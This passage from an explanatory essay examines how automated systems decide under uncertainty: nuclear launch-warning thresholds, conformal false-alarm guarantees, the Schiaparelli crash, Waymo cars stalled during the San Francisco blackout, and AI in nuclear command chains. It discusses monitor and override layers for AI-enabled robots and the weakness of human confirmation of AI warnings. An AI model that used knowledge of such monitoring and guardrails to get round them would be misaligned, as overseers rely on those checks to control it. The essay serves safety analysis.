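The figure for launching is probably too low. A launch would mainly save the missiles from destruction in their silos, not the cities under attack, and submarines at sea could still retaliate without those missiles. If launching by mistake would do 999 times as much harm as a launch in a real attack would prevent, the threshold is 99.9 percent, and the evidence has to be about 98 million times more likely in an attack than without one. The counterargument is that a first wave might also destroy the means of giving orders. Hart and Goldwater warn that submarine missiles could quickly knock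 out many of the ground-based sensors and command posts.

The first row roughly matches SAC's instruction before June 1980, which was to alert the bombers on any indication of an attack. Hart and Goldwater defended this as a "prudent step", because the aircraft had only minutes to escape. But they treated the alert as having almost no downside, and a small risk of escalation would change that. If one alert in 100,000 led the Soviet Union to start a war, and that war were ten times as bad as losing the bombers, that risk alone would make F about 11 times larger, and the required evidence would rise in proportion.

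The revised instruction was to check the direct sensor data first under most conditions, which gave the duty officer a lot of evidence with little delay. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the next piece of evidence could change the decision and the delay would do less harm than a mistake. Once the bombers no longer have time to escape, waiting has the same effect as deciding not to send them.

Hart and Goldwater also recommended that the people who judge whether an attack is under way should not manage the response. In the formula, one group would estimate p and another would weigh F against M. Hart and Goldwater admitted that the idea had received little or no formal study, though nobody they asked disagreed with it.

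*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar division for robots, with one layer that monitors the robot and estimates risk, and another that can reject its plans or override its movements. Engineers could then test and update each layer separately. The intervention layer must be impossible to bypass.

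### What a statistical threshold guarantees

The cost rule needs a probability, and an OOD score isn't one. A conformal p-value turns any score into a number with a guarantee attached. Engineers set aside n familiar readings that they didn't use to build the detector, called calibration examples, and compute the score of each. For a new reading,

p-value = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

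For instance, if 4 of 999 calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, the p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005.

The guarantee comes from ranking the new reading's score against those of the 999 calibration examples. If all 1,000 readings come from the same source, the new one is equally likely to take any place, so its chance of landing in the top five is at most 0.005. A system that flags every p-value of 0.005 or less will therefore flag at most 0.5 percent of familiar readings on average, whatever the score measures. The rate can be somewhat higher with an unlucky set of calibration examples.

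With n calibration examples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so certifying a false-alarm rate of one in a million requires 999,999 of them. If each routine conference had supplied one example, NORAD would have needed about 400 years to collect them at the 1979–1980 rate. The examples would also have to come from the same conditions as the new reading. The number of routine conferences nearly tripled, which suggests that conditions didn't stay the same for even two years.

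The guarantee doesn't cover misses, as with any threshold set from familiar data alone. A detector that scored readings at random would satisfy it but catch only 0.5 percent of unfamiliar readings.

A low p-value is also easy to misread as a high probability of attack. With about 2,470 routine events a year, a threshold of 0.005 would still flag about 12 harmless ones. False-alarm rates can also add up when a system uses several thresholds. In FORTRESS, the robot system that compares new scenes with a list of dangers, Ganai and colleagues use a conformal method to set a separate threshold for each danger. With ten dangers and a false-alarm limit of 1 percent for each, the total rate could reach 10 percent.

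### A lander that overruled its own check

A threshold determines when a system treats an input as suspect, but someone still has to decide what the system does next. The European Space Agency (ESA) lost a Mars lander because of a poor decision about this.

The Schiaparelli lander entered the Martian atmosphere on 19 October 2016. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the public version of the inquiry's report, reconstructs the failure from data the lander transmitted during its descent. When the parachute opened, the lander swung so fast that its rotation sensor reached the top of its range and raised a flag. While the flag was up, the software assumed that the lander was still turning at the maximum rate in one direction, when it was swinging back and forth. By the end, the computer's estimate of the lander's orientation was wrong by about 165 degrees, or almost upside down.

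The mistake did no harm until the radar came on. The radar measured the distance to the ground along the lander's axis, and the computer converted this to a height:

height = distance × cos(tilt)

The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so a distance of 3.7 km became a height of about −3.6 km, far below the surface.

The software compared the radar data with the motion sensor's, and the comparison failed for more than five seconds. It then accepted the radar data anyway, because the lander couldn't land without them. The designers had planned for a faulty radar but not for a wrong orientation, so the software never checked the orientation estimate, which was the one at fault.

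Three seconds later the lander released its parachute. Its thrusters fired for three seconds instead of the planned 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*. The rule for switching them off used the lander's total energy, and a large negative height made that energy look very low. Schiaparelli fell from about 3.7 km and hit the ground at roughly 150 metres per second.

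The swinging was outside the range the designers had planned for, even though their own simulations had shown that rotation rates above 150 degrees per second were possible. In later NASA simulations, the rotation rate exceeded the sensor's limit in a significant number of cases. The engineers also believed that the flag would last only 15 milliseconds. At 150 degrees per second, that would have added an error of about 2 degrees, whereas an error of 165 degrees takes more than a second to build up. The inquiry concluded that the landing would probably have succeeded with the shorter flag.

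Simple checks could still have saved the lander. The inquiry recommended that software reject a negative altitude, or one that drops from 3.7 km to below zero within a second. The radar echoes were also evidence that the lander was the right way up, because an upside-down radar would have been pointing at the sky.

But rejecting a bad value only helps if the system has something else to do. Schiaparelli couldn't pause its descent while it waited for instructions. The inquiry suggested a backup mode that would use the radar to work out the lander's orientation. The lander had some time to try this, since it dropped its parachute 76 seconds before the expected landing. Because it couldn't undo the release, keeping the parachute for a few more seconds would have left more options open.

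### Cars that waited for an answer

Waymo's driverless taxis could stop and ask for help, but this caused a different failure during a power cut on 20 December 2025. The cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The cars' software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes also asks a remote worker for confirmation. Waymo (2026) told its state regulator that a car then waits until somebody answers.

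Signals started failing around noon, and Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the number of requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions for answers. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of Waymo's cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) mistakenly reports this as more than 1,500 stuck cars. The count includes stops in ordinary traffic jams, not just those involving dark signals. More than 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

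KQED also reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. As a hypothetical example, if each request took one minute, the team could answer 70 a minute. Cars would hardly wait at 60 requests a minute, but at 100 the backlog would grow by 30 every minute. After ten minutes, 300 cars would be waiting, and a new request would take more than four minutes to reach an operator. Waiting cars also block the road, which can prompt further requests.

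The requests came together because they had the same cause. A team large enough to handle a few broken signals at a time is too small for a blackout, just as three radars of the same type don't give three independent readings in a solar storm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the confirmation rule dated from the company's early deployment and had worked in smaller outages. The staffing and the rule seem to have been more of a problem than the way the cars were built or their software. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

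Waymo's second backup, a telephone line for emergency workers who need a car moved, was overloaded too. According to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city's dispatchers called it 31 times that afternoon and evening, and one of them spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. A stopped car delayed an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service, because turning away passengers didn't clear the cars from the streets.

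The agency acknowledges that its records can't separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout. But they do show that stopping is not always a safe fallback. Dozens of cars waiting at junctions can block a city's emergency routes, even though a single one does little harm. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some of the robotaxis were blocking each other, so workers might have had to move them in a particular order. That is difficult when the system handles each car's request separately.

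Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so cars there need less confirmation. This gives the cars the background knowledge they lacked, much as the Norwegian launch notice could have done for the Russian radar crew. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout, which suggests many of the requests were unnecessary. But neither of Waymo's accounts gives how often a worker told a car not to go, so it's hard to judge how much safety the confirmations added.

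### Choosing what happens when doubt persists

After five seconds of contradictory data, Schiaparelli's software reached its time limit and the lander carried on as if nothing were wrong. Waymo's cars apparently had no time limit and waited for as long as it took to get an answer. Designers have to choose what a system does when uncertainty isn't resolved in time, and the cost rule suggests choosing the default that does the least harm if it turns out to be wrong. A car might pull out of the traffic lane after a minute without an answer, and a missile warning centre would protect the forces without launching anything.

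The least harmful default also depends on where the system operates. *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* (Kojima, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) notes that an emergency stop button is enough for a robot in a closed factory, but not for one that works among people, who may need help after an accident.

FORTRESS, a system by Ganai and colleagues, looks for fallbacks before it needs them. While a drone is flying normally, a vision-language model searches the camera images for places that fit a description such as "empty, horizontal building roofs" and stores their positions. If an alarm comes, a planner looks for a path to one of them and judges each path by its most dangerous point, because the model sometimes picks bad landing places, such as ones close to people. The planner also checks for dangers unrelated to the alarm, since a drone avoiding a fire engine shouldn't land on the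 burning building.

Bomber crews followed a crude version of this approach, since they had rehearsed their escape long before any alarm.

### Who has to confirm a nuclear warning?

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping have agreed to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, and Messmer suggests extending the agreement to all nuclear-armed states. As she describes it, the agreement covers only the launch decision, so an AI system could still produce the warning that a president acts on.

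*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans to develop technology that combines satellite, radar and intelligence data to find connections that analysts might miss. In 2024, the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force that would use each object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks, though people still interpret the warnings.

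The best argument for automating more of this work is that it could save time. Messmer writes that AI could find patterns in the data faster than people can, giving leaders longer to decide. Agahi adds that AI could expose faulty sensors and compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles. The American system already made that comparison in 1980, so AI would have to do it better to be an improvement there.

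*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. An opponent may doubt that a leader would really retaliate, but has less reason to doubt a machine that will do so automatically. However, the machine would also respond to a false alarm. It would fire by default if nobody intervened, which is the opposite of what the cost rule recommends.

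Agahi, however, argues that deciding whether a launch is a genuine threat takes political and military context that an AI system may lack. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current systems could amplify people's blind spots, speed up escalation and flood leaders with information. If a machine analyses the satellite data four minutes sooner, leaders can use those minutes to wait for the radars, or they can decide four minutes earlier, in which case the faster analysis has made things worse.

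In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisit their argument from two years earlier that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. Whether the opportunities outweigh the risks will depend largely on what the people in the chain can check for themselves.

Requiring a human to confirm each warning can add very little protection. If the officer sees only the machine's summary and accepts half of its false alarms, the confirmation only doubles the odds that an attack is real, as the second check did when it raised the probability from 1 to 2 percent. The experiments on automation bias make that rate of acceptance plausible. The human may also have too little time. Messmer cites reports that the people who used Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying targets, didn't have long enough to verify its recommendations. Agahi cites the strike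 on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed more than 150 people, as an example of acting on AI-generated assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them.

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that human authority over a launch is so far a broad political principle, which states still have to turn into operational safeguards. SAC's 1980 instruction is a good model for such a safeguard because it required a specific officer to look at specific data that hadn't passed through the suspect computer. An equivalent rule for AI would give the officer sensor readings that no model had selected or summarised, and enough time to read them.

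In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called on every nuclear-armed state to review its systems for such weaknesses, because AI integration is already under way and the safeguards are not in place. San Francisco's blackout suggests that these reviews should test whether the people who must confirm a warning can still do so when every screen and telephone needs their attention at once.
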